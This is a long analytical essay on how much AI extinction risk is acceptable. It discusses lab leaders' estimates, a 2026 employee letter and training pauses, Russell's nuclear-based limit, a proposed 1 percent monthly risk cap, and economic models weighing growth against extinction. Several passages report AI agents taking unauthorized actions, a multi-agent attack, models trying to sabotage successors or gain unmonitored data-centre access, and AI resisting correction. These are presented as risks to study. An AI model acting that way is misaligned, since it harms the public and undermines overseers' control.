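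Mowshowitz complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. He accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same approach will work for superintelligence. He adds that Amodei has to believe it will, since nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. That may explain why Amodei believes this, but it is not evidence that he is wrong.

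Pichai gave a more hopeful version of the argument. He told Fridman that P(doom) is partly self-correcting because all of humanity would work to lower it if it became high enough. He could call the underlying risk high and still be optimistic because he expected people to act to reduce it.

Self-correction requires a warning that people recognise in time. It could fail if AI systems became dangerous faster than governments could respond, or if the first clear sign of danger were the catastrophe itself. It could also fail if too many people shared Pichai's optimism, because people who expect others to deal with a threat have less reason to act. Pichai said that organising all of humanity is very hard, but that a single organisation with the right incentives can achieve almost anything. Google is such an organisation, and it could start reducing the risk without waiting for everyone else.

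### Wanting to see it happen

Musk has given the most personal reason. After xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely turn out well, but he had somewhat made peace with the possibility that it wouldn't. Even if it didn't, he said, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Musk may have been expressing resignation more than giving a reason to build AI. If superintelligence is coming whatever he does, it is reasonable to hope to see it. But his company is helping to bring it about. Russell says Musk still seems to talk about the existential risk while being "in the race".

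Musk's wish to be there to see AI, even if it turns out badly, is a much weaker reason to build it than Scott Aaronson's curiosity. Aaronson set a limit of 2 percent on the risk he would accept, and the reward he had in mind was for everyone. Musk was talking about what he himself would get, and his wish would be satisfied at any P(doom).

### What the employees asked for

Some of the people who build AI have been pressing for a way to slow its development. In late July 2026, about a week after news of the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The same day, according to the policy analysts Fist and Khan, Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The letter later passed 1,300 signatures.

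Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of the signatures by company, with staff totals taken from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz pointed out that xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, was missing. These percentages are a poor measure of opinion, since some employees may have agreed without signing and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. But the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so concern about the pace extends to senior staff.

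The signatories gave different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no company would leave on its own. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping but signed because coordination could reduce unlikely but terrible risks.

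Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to discussing an acceptable level of risk. He warned that competition rewards whichever company or country is willing to "accept the most risk". If he is right, the developer that tolerates the most risk could set the pace for everyone, and a cautious executive's private limit would have little effect unless governments enforced it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter badly understated the danger. The letter calls a better future "not guaranteed", while by his summary, experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language, but thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct.

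### The pauses after the summer's incidents

Within weeks of the letter, both companies had paused some of their work. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August 2026, after finding that its forthcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Three days later, Heath (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) was still on hold while the company studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

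In mid-August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes some pauses that the company disclosed on 1 September. After three incidents in which its agents acted without permission, Anthropic had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had since resumed.

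The incidents seem a likelier cause of the pauses than the letter, since both companies were responding to what their own models had done. However, Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but urged the companies to act "proactively" next time, before any loss of control.

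The timing suggests that an executive's P(doom) has little direct influence on when a company pauses. Amodei gave his 25 percent figure almost a year before the incidents, and Anthropic went on training more powerful models. Visible failures then led it to suspend some of that training within weeks. A company may have good reason to respond to a specific failure rather than a general estimate, because the failure shows engineers what to fix. But a company that waits for failures before pausing has no protection against a catastrophe that comes without smaller failures first.

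### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

The argument became much more public on 9 September, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he accused both companies of failing to act responsibly and of racing "straight to self-improving superintelligence". He expected AI systems to be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

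Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment who answered Coxon with an estimate of more than 10 percent, also said that Anthropic was trying its best. His estimate is more precise than Amodei's because it specifies both an outcome, the death of everyone, and a period, ten years. The two estimates are compatible, since that outcome is only one of the ways things could go really badly.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. His figure was unusual mainly because of who gave it and when. Anthropic was weeks away from a public share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios pointed out that influential people in AI had been giving similar estimates for years. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent.

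Hubinger did not say that a 10 percent risk was acceptable, and staying in his job doesn't imply that he thinks so, since he may believe his safety work lowers the risk. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. A pretraining researcher who thinks capabilities are advancing recklessly cannot as easily claim to reduce the risk by staying.

### Amodei's slowdown and the six-week delay

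Three days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies soon supported the call.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which showed him what a group of badly behaved agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not say that the risk had crossed some limit.

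Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's. Amodei stressed that under this pacing companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

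In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and had delayed pretraining the next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, this was the kind of proactive pause that Roon had asked for.

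The six-week delay puts Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up much of a lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which may matter more than the delay.

Six weeks is much less impressive as time for safety research, since Amodei said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He hoped for a coordinated slowdown, in which every company could use the time without losing ground, but Anthropic took this delay alone. He has not said how much he expects the delay to lower the chance of catastrophe, or how low that chance must be for pretraining to begin in January.

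## What limits do other dangerous technologies and proposed AI rules set?

AI executives have not said how much risk would make them stop, but regulators in other industries set numerical limits on the risk of disaster. Two proposals would set such a limit for AI, but they differ by a factor of millions. Stuart Russell thinks the chance of human extinction should be no higher than about 1 in 100 million a year. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, suggests, as an example, that each leading company could run a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe every month. Russell was asking how much risk people should have to tolerate, while the AI Futures Project was asking how low the United States could push the risk without falling behind China.

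### Russell's argument from nuclear power

In his interview with Whitworth, Russell started from the chance of a nuclear meltdown that society already tolerates, which he took to be 1 in 10 million a year. Extinction would be far worse, so he reasoned that its acceptable chance must be lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

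Russell did not explain the last step, but we can work backwards. A risk 100,000 times his looser limit, or a million times his stricter one, is 0.1 percent a year, which is about 10 percent over a century. If the 10 percent applied to the next ten years instead, as in Evan Hubinger's estimate, the yearly risk would be about 1 percent, which is a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times his stricter one.

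His figures vary. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell has also used 1 in a million a year for a meltdown and 1 in 100 million for extinction, which he likened to the risk from an asteroid. In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the human race would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". But he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero.

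The meltdown figure changed tenfold between these accounts while the looser extinction limit stayed at 1 in 100 million, so Russell does not seem to calculate one from the other. His limit seems to be a judgement that extinction should be much less likely than the worst industrial accidents.

Russell wants governments to enforce limits like this. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he urged them to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, so the limit for a financial crash could be looser than the limit for extinction. Developers would have to show that their risk was below the limit before releasing a product. He said in February 2026 that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called a dereliction of duty (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian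 roulette' in the AI arms race*). Much of his objection is that the public hasn't consented, and he asked Whitworth who gives AI's enthusiasts the right to risk everyone's extinction.

### How well the comparison holds

Russell does not say whether his meltdown figure is for one reactor or for all of them. The world has roughly 400 working reactors. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance of melting down in a year, the chance of a meltdown somewhere would be about 1 in 25,000 a year, which is 400 times higher. This worldwide figure sets a less strict limit, but it is the fairer comparison because extinction can happen only once and affects everyone.

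The nuclear industry's record is also much worse than Russell's figure. At 1 in 25,000 a year, people should expect to wait thousands of years between meltdowns, but the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all happened between 1979 and 2011. Several societies turned against nuclear power in response, but people have still lived with a far higher risk than Russell says they find acceptable.

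Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, but nobody has comparable data for an AI takeover. Experience alone could never show that AI met Russell's limit, because an observer would need about 300 million years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million. Developers would instead have to show from the system's design why it could not go wrong.

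Russell accepts this. He compares living with AI more powerful than people to putting all of humanity on an aeroplane that takes off and never lands. The plane has to work perfectly for ever although nobody has tested it, so he thinks nobody should board without being certain that everyone has done their job. His research aims at AI systems with mathematical guarantees of good behaviour. In practice, his limit amounts to a ban until somebody can give such a guarantee. No developer today could demonstrate that the risk is below 1 in 100 million or that it is zero, so it makes little difference which of the two he chooses.

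Russell also admits that it is hard to say what a developer should guarantee. He told Handelsblatt that an aircraft is safe if it touches the ground only when someone wants it to. AI systems have so many uses that no such simple definition covers the harm they could do. He therefore suggests forbidding specific behaviour by AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission, posing as humans or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Regulators could check compliance with these rules more easily than they could check a probability. But Russell says a rule is effective only if obeying it guarantees an acceptable level of risk, and he gives no reason to think that these prohibitions would bring the risk of extinction below 1 in 100 million.

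Russell's limit is surprisingly lenient given how many people extinction would kill. If a bad meltdown kills 10,000 people, extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many. Reducing the acceptable chance in proportion to the deaths would put it at about 1 in 8 trillion a year, but Russell's limit is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his meltdown figure. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction even worse on the impersonal view.

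AI's possible benefits are a reason to accept more risk. According to Koch, Russell says we accept the risk of a meltdown because the benefit of nuclear power is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. The acceptable risk therefore depends partly on the benefits, but Russell's limit for AI doesn't take them into account. A 1 in 100 million chance of extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths a year among people now alive. Someone who counts only existing people, and who expects AI to prevent even a small fraction of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, would find Russell's limit far too strict.

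Russell's best answer is that many of the promised benefits do not require AGI. His example is the AI models that predict how proteins fold, which are specialised for that one problem and earned their developers a Nobel prize in 2024. If tools like these can deliver most of the medical benefits, AGI adds less than its supporters suppose, and there is less reason to take risks for it. But it is hard to know in advance how much specialised tools can do.

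Handelsblatt's interviewer pointed out that countries also build weapons, and do not insist on zero risk that whole nations will be destroyed. Russell conceded the point, but replied that governments make enormous efforts to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, while companies are spreading AI as quickly and widely as possible. That is a fair criticism of how governments treat AI, but it does not justify basing the limit on the risk of a nuclear meltdown. Basing it on the risk of nuclear war that governments have tolerated would give a far higher limit.

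The exact figure therefore has little support, but Russell's conclusion does not depend on it. Even if the right limit were 1,000 times looser, at 1 in 100,000 a year, a 10 percent risk over a century would still be about 100 times too high.

### A cap of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project published its proposals in August 2026, a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. It suggested that the government begin with simple measures and move on to more demanding ones. The simplest is a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable. Later the government could require companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers and for published safety research, or forbid them to use their newest models to help with AI research, perhaps for nine months.

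These rules all slow AI down, but they limit risk only indirectly. The group thinks the best system in principle would directly limit the risk each company creates. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company over the limit would have to become safer, for instance by slowing down, switching to a less efficient but safer design, or withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor.

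The 1 percent figure comes from an illustrative example covering the period between the arrival of AI that can fully automate coding and AI that beats the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. The assessors in the example judge that regulation could lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The AI Futures Project calculates that, with three leading companies, this averages roughly 1 percent a month for each company.

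We can check this with the formula for repeated risks. If each of three companies has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a month, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^3, or about 97 percent. A total risk of 40 percent leaves a 60 percent chance of getting through, so the number of months *n* has to satisfy

0.99^(3*n*) = 0.6,

which gives *n* ≈ 17.

Seventeen months is close to the 18 that the transition would take at full speed, but the regulation is meant to slow it down. If the companies used the extra year that the group thinks the United States could spare, the transition would last 30 months. Three companies each running a 1 percent risk every month would then have a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, rather than 40 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, each would have to average just under 0.6 percent a month. The group offers its numbers only as an example,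 so the error is not serious, but it shows how much the total risk allowed by a monthly limit depends on how long the limit applies.

The 1 percent is also an average. The early months would probably be safer than the later ones, so the group says the maximum for any single month would have to be higher. A 75 percent risk over 18 months is equivalent to about 2.5 percent a month for each of three companies, so the cap would cut the monthly risk by more than half.

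### Why the cap is so high

Kokotajlo's group calls its threshold "enormously high" and compares it with a rule for aircraft. The group says the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. A 1 percent monthly risk is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the disaster would be far worse than a plane crash.

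The table converts these limits to yearly figures, assuming that each risk stays constant all year and that the aircraft is always in the air. It also includes a slightly higher ceiling that the economist Li Gan uses to test the idea of a monthly cap.

| Limit | What it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's limit for AI | Human extinction | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| Russell's nuclear figure | A meltdown | 1 in 10 million |
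| FAA limit | Catastrophic failure of one aircraft | About 1 in 114,000 |
| AI Futures Project cap, one company | Existential catastrophe | 11 percent |
| AI Futures Project cap, three companies | Existential catastrophe | 30 percent |
| Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, three companies | Irreversible loss of control | 45 percent |

The group's figure is so high because the group chose a level it thinks the United States could reach alone, assuming China does not regulate its own companies adequately. It estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, which leaves room for perhaps a year of delay. The United States could tighten the limit if China also slowed down, or relax it if China sped up.

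This makes the cap different in kind from Russell's, which sets an acceptable level of risk and should not rise just because a rival becomes more reckless. The group accepts 40 percent only because it thinks the alternative is 75 percent. The rule for adjusting the cap could also backfire if China copied it, because each government could treat the other's higher limit as a reason to raise its own.

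The group says even 1 percent might be extremely hard to achieve because AI would be changing so quickly. A company might need plans for what to do if a new model turned out more capable than expected, or if a model tried to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. It would also need managers certain to follow those plans.

Enforcing the cap would depend on whose estimates the government trusted. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. If the government weights them equally, the average is 2.55 percent, which is far over the limit. If it gives the lower estimate nine-tenths of the weight, the average falls to 0.59 percent and the company passes. Experts disagree about AI by at least this much, so whoever chose the assessors would largely decide which companies passed. The group recognises that companies would press assessors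 for low estimates, and that a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Rules about computing power are a cruder way to limit risk, but they are harder to abuse.

The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. A takeover could happen gradually, and the group doubts that it would become irreversible at one obvious moment. It might become irreversible when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, or only after a billion people have died. An early marker gives governments time to act, but it is harder to agree on and would make the same company look riskier.

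### Can a government limit both risk and delay?

A company might need years of safety work to get below a risk cap, and by then China could have overtaken it. Gan asks under what conditions a regulator could promise both to limit the monthly risk and to finish by a deadline. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

Gan models a company that divides its computing power among paying customers, research that makes its models more capable and research that makes them safer. The hazard rate in any month is

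[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × *e*^(−*S*).

*F* is the capability of the company's best model, and *h*(*F*) is the danger of running a model that capable. Training a stronger model adds a separate danger, *k*(*F*), for each unit of capability gained. *v* is how fast the company gains capability, and *S* is its stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to *S* halves the danger from the current model and every later one.

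Under the formula, slowing down does not always help. A company that halves its speed halves the monthly danger from training stronger models, but the work takes twice as long. The total danger from training is therefore unchanged, and the company spends twice as long running each dangerous model. Extra time helps if researchers use it to increase *S*. In one of Gan's examples, safety research achieves nothing, a rule stretches development from 18 months to 30 by holding back capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

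Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project's example, including the 75 percent risk at full speed and the permissible delay of one year. The monthly ceiling on risk is about 4.9 percent for three companies together, or 1.6 percent each. In this scenario, three-quarters of the risk at full speed falls in the last three months. The ceiling would therefore have no effect for about a year, after which companies could no longer continue at full speed.

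Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's baseline productivity, and the full reduction would take at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive, the reduction would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. Satisfying both might be possible only if productivity were at least 17.2/30, or about 57 percent, of the baseline.

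A real company would need somewhat better productivity than that, because it also has to spend some computing power on building the final model. Gan proposes that it spend a year on safety research alone, then follow its original development path a year late. On Gan's assumptions, the company would by then have four times as much computing power, so research that once took half of it would take an eighth. The company could put the rest into more safety research. With this plan, it could keep both promises if its productivity is at least 69 percent of the baseline. At that level, the total chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

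This result is encouraging, but Gan derived the baseline productivity from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If that guess is too optimistic, so is the 8 percent figure. The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will protect people equally well from much stronger ones. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling their successors is a reason to doubt this. Gan finds that the plan fails even at the baseline productivity if half the knowledge loses its value as models improve.

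Under the plan, customers would get no AI services from the company for 30 months. Gan also describes a version with 7.5 months of pure safety research, in which customers would lose about 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years. That version works only if safety research reaches the full baseline productivity, and it too leaves an 8 percent risk, four times the highest risk Scott Aaronson said he might accept.

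The monthly ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. If the three companies ran the maximum permitted risk for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than if they went at full speed. The total is much lower under Gan's plan because the monthly risk stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A government concerned about the total could directly cap how much risk companies may take over the whole period.

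### What experts think a limit should rest on

Russell took his limit from another industry, while the AI Futures Project asked what was achievable. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how governments and companies should choose limits, but not how high to set them. In the autumn of 2024, 166 experts from universities, government, business and civil society rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

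No method of justifying a risk threshold had strong support. Average scores were 0.63 for expert opinion, 0.61 for thresholds from other dangerous industries and 0.59 for weighing costs against benefits, all between neutral and "somewhat agree". Respondents were also worried (average 0.82) that thresholds from other industries might not suit AI. Many presumably thought such thresholds worth consulting but not copying, which seems a reasonable way to treat Russell's nuclear comparison.

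The experts were neutral (−0.02) about a threshold based on the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving. People may take a risk without finding it acceptable, so this method has the same weakness as inferring what risk an engineer accepts from their job. Drivers also choose their own journeys and get most of the benefit. The experts' neutrality does not mean they would ignore a poll asking people directly what risk of catastrophe they would accept.

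The experts did want the public to have a say, but less of one than other groups. The average score was 0.66 for input from the public, 1.12 for AI companies and 1.43 for academics. Some respondents worried that members of the public lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason to leave estimates of the risk to specialists, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk everyone should bear, since people can know how a model works without knowing what its benefits are worth. The experts gave a higher score, 1.04, to input from the people most affected by the risk, who are the public if the risk is extinction.

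The experts were firmer about who should not set thresholds. They strongly rejected AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected. Conflicts of interest were among their greatest concerns (1.54), and they expected companies to play down risks to stay under a limit.

Russell and the AI Futures Project both want limits that companies must obey, but the experts were less sure. They strongly agreed, with an average score of 1.49, that a company whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before releasing it. But their average was 0.00 on whether exceeding the threshold should automatically block the release. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the poor quality of risk estimates. That worry is sensible, since a bad estimate could trigger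 a ban on a safe system. But a bad estimate could also let a dangerous system through, so unreliable estimates are as much a reason for a wider safety margin as for a looser rule.

Most experts preferred two limits to one. A risk above the higher limit would be unacceptable, and a company would not need to do anything more about a risk below the lower one. In between, it would have to keep reducing the risk unless the cost was grossly out of proportion to the benefit, a principle that safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable". A single monthly cap of 1 percent, by contrast, would give a company with a monthly risk of 0.9 percent no reason to reduce it, even if a cheap precaution could halve it.

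The survey's averages can hide disagreement, since a score of zero may mean that everyone was neutral or that opposing answers cancelled out. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The experts answered almost two years before the Hugging Face attack, so some may now favour stricter rules.

### What companies and laws use instead

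AI companies have mostly based their limits on what their models can do rather than on probabilities. Schuett and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were using such capability thresholds in 2025. If a model gains a dangerous ability, the company has to add adequate safeguards, or pause development or release until it can.

An ability is easier to test than the probability of extinction. A company can measure, for example, whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. But deciding whether safeguards are adequate still depends on how much risk is acceptable. The experts agreed, at 1.13, that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which abilities. So a company that promises adequate safeguards without naming an acceptable level of risk can largely decide for itself when it has kept its promise.

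One remedy would be to choose an acceptable level of risk and then work out which AI abilities would exceed it. Experts outside the private sector leaned towards this approach, with an average of 0.70, while those in the private sector were neutral, at −0.08. The private-sector experts may have had less faith in risk estimates, but they also work in the sector the rule would apply to.

The European Union's AI Act uses an even less direct measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the Act, a general-purpose model may pose a risk to society as a whole if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Regulators can check this easily, but the experts agreed, at 1.20, that training computation should never be the only test of whether a risk is unacceptable. A small model can be more dangerous than a large one, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same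 computation.

A limit like the AI Futures Project's would need assessors willing to state probabilities. The project points to METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, as an existing example of outside assessment. Several companies have given METR information for its *Frontier Risk Report*, but the report contains no numerical estimates of risk, so a regulator could not use it to tell whether a company's risk was above 1 percent a month.

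## How much extinction risk is faster economic growth worth?

Russell's limit doesn't account for what AI might be worth to people. Economists have tried to include this by asking how much extra consumption would make up for a given chance of extinction. In the best-known attempt, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones found that an AI that raised economic growth to 10 percent a year could be worth a 35 percent risk of extinction or only a 2 percent risk, depending mostly on how much people gain from becoming very rich. Jones was trying to find out which assumptions matter, not to settle whether to shut AI down.

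### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone and wants the highest expected welfare. The planner can run an advanced AI for any number of years. Each year of running it raises consumption per person by 10 percent, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1 percent for illustration. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that if humanity survives, people enjoy the higher consumption forever.

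The planner also needs to know what a year of life is worth. Economists commonly value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, which comes to $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Jones puts average consumption at $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption.

The first year of AI is worth the risk on these figures. It raises consumption by 10 percent, while a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life worth 6 times a year's consumption is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. But as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth. If the AI carried a 2 percent yearly risk instead, the expected loss would be 12 percent even in the first year, and the planner should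 never switch it on.

### Why it matters whether utility has a ceiling

How soon the planner should stop depends on the curvature of utility, written γ. Utility is economists' measure of how well off someone is, and an extra dollar usually adds less of it for a rich person than for a poor one. Doubling a person's consumption divides the utility they get from an extra dollar by 2^γ, so it halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2.

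If today's average American consumption is 1 and being dead has a utility of 0, Jones's assumptions give these formulas for the utility of consuming *c*:

*u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility)

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, if γ = 2

Both give life today a utility of 6, to match the value of a year of life. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 to utility, without limit. If the curvature, γ, is 2, utility can never reach 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life at most one-sixth better than it is now. Economists call this bounded utility, and it applies whenever γ is above 1.

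With logarithmic utility, consumption must rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. The planner should therefore run the AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If the utility function has a curvature of 2, consumption only needs to rise by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years at a total risk of 4 percent. A curvature of 3 roughly halves that time and risk.

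The planner would choose these risks when free to stop at any time, but would tolerate higher ones. The 40 years of growth would raise utility from 6 to 10, so a planner who had to accept or reject all of it at once should accept any risk below 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent.

### The break-even risk of a single launch

Jones also models AI as a single launch, which either kills everyone immediately or makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year from then on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. If *U*₀ is the total future welfare without AI and *U*_AI is the total after a successful launch, the break-even risk is

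δ* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*_AI.

This is the formula used above for Aaronson's bargain, with no danger from declining it.

To get the totals, Jones adds up the utility of all future years but discounts later ones by 2 percent a year. Half of that reflects the 1 percent of people who die each year, and the other half is impatience, after allowing for births. With a curvature of 2, the totals are

*U*₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

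*U*_AI = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. With logarithmic utility, they are

*U*₀ = 6/0.02 + 0.02/0.02² = 350

*U*_AI = 6/0.02 + 0.10/0.02² = 550

and the break-even risk is 36 percent. Fivefold faster growth adds 57 percent to the value of the future in the logarithmic case, but only 5 percent when utility has a ceiling.

The table gives Jones's own results. He uses a curvature of 1.01 to approximate logarithmic utility, so his first figure is 35 percent rather than 36.

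| Curvature | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The column for infinite consumption describes a singularity, in which AI improves so fast that it makes everyone infinitely rich at once. With a curvature of 2, this is barely better than 10 percent growth. With logarithmic utility, which is a curvature of exactly 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and notes that economists mostly assume a curvature above 1 anyway. But anyone who rejects logarithmic utility because of this conclusion is using an intuition about acceptable risk to choose the model, so the low break-even risks that follow aren't independent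 support for that intuition.

### If AI also cuts mortality

The last two columns show the case where AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The break-even risk then rises to more than 25 percent, even when utility is sharply curved. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change how long people live, so the gain from longer lives isn't limited by the ceiling on what consumption can add.

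Almost all of the increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality but did not raise growth, the break-even risk at a curvature of 2 would still be about 26 percent. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on AI extending lives, and Bostrom bases his calculation on the same benefit.

Amodei puts the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. Suppose all of that were a chance of extinction. A planner who expected AI only to speed up growth should refuse the risk unless utility were close to logarithmic, but one who shared Amodei's hopes for medicine might accept it.

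### A limit close to zero

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model and reach a much more cautious conclusion. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. In their view, growth would explode only if AI also took over the important decisions, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow everything down. The planner therefore can't get the full economic benefit without risking a takeover.

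Their preferred case assumes growth of 30 percent a year after a takeover, a discount rate of 3 percent and a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic. The planner should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028 percent, but the table it draws on and the later discussion both give 0.28 percent.) The limit falls to about 0.0012 percent, or 1 in 87,000, with a curvature of 2 and rises to 45 percent with logarithmic utility.

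Growiec and Prettner also allow for an AI that serves people well at first and destroys them later, which could happen if its goals were slightly wrong and it resisted correction. In their preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The discount rate explains why the same planner refuses a 0.3 percent risk today. At 3 percent a year, everything after year 196 makes up only about 0.28 percent of the discounted value of the future. To this planner, losing all of it for certain is therefore about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of losing everything now.

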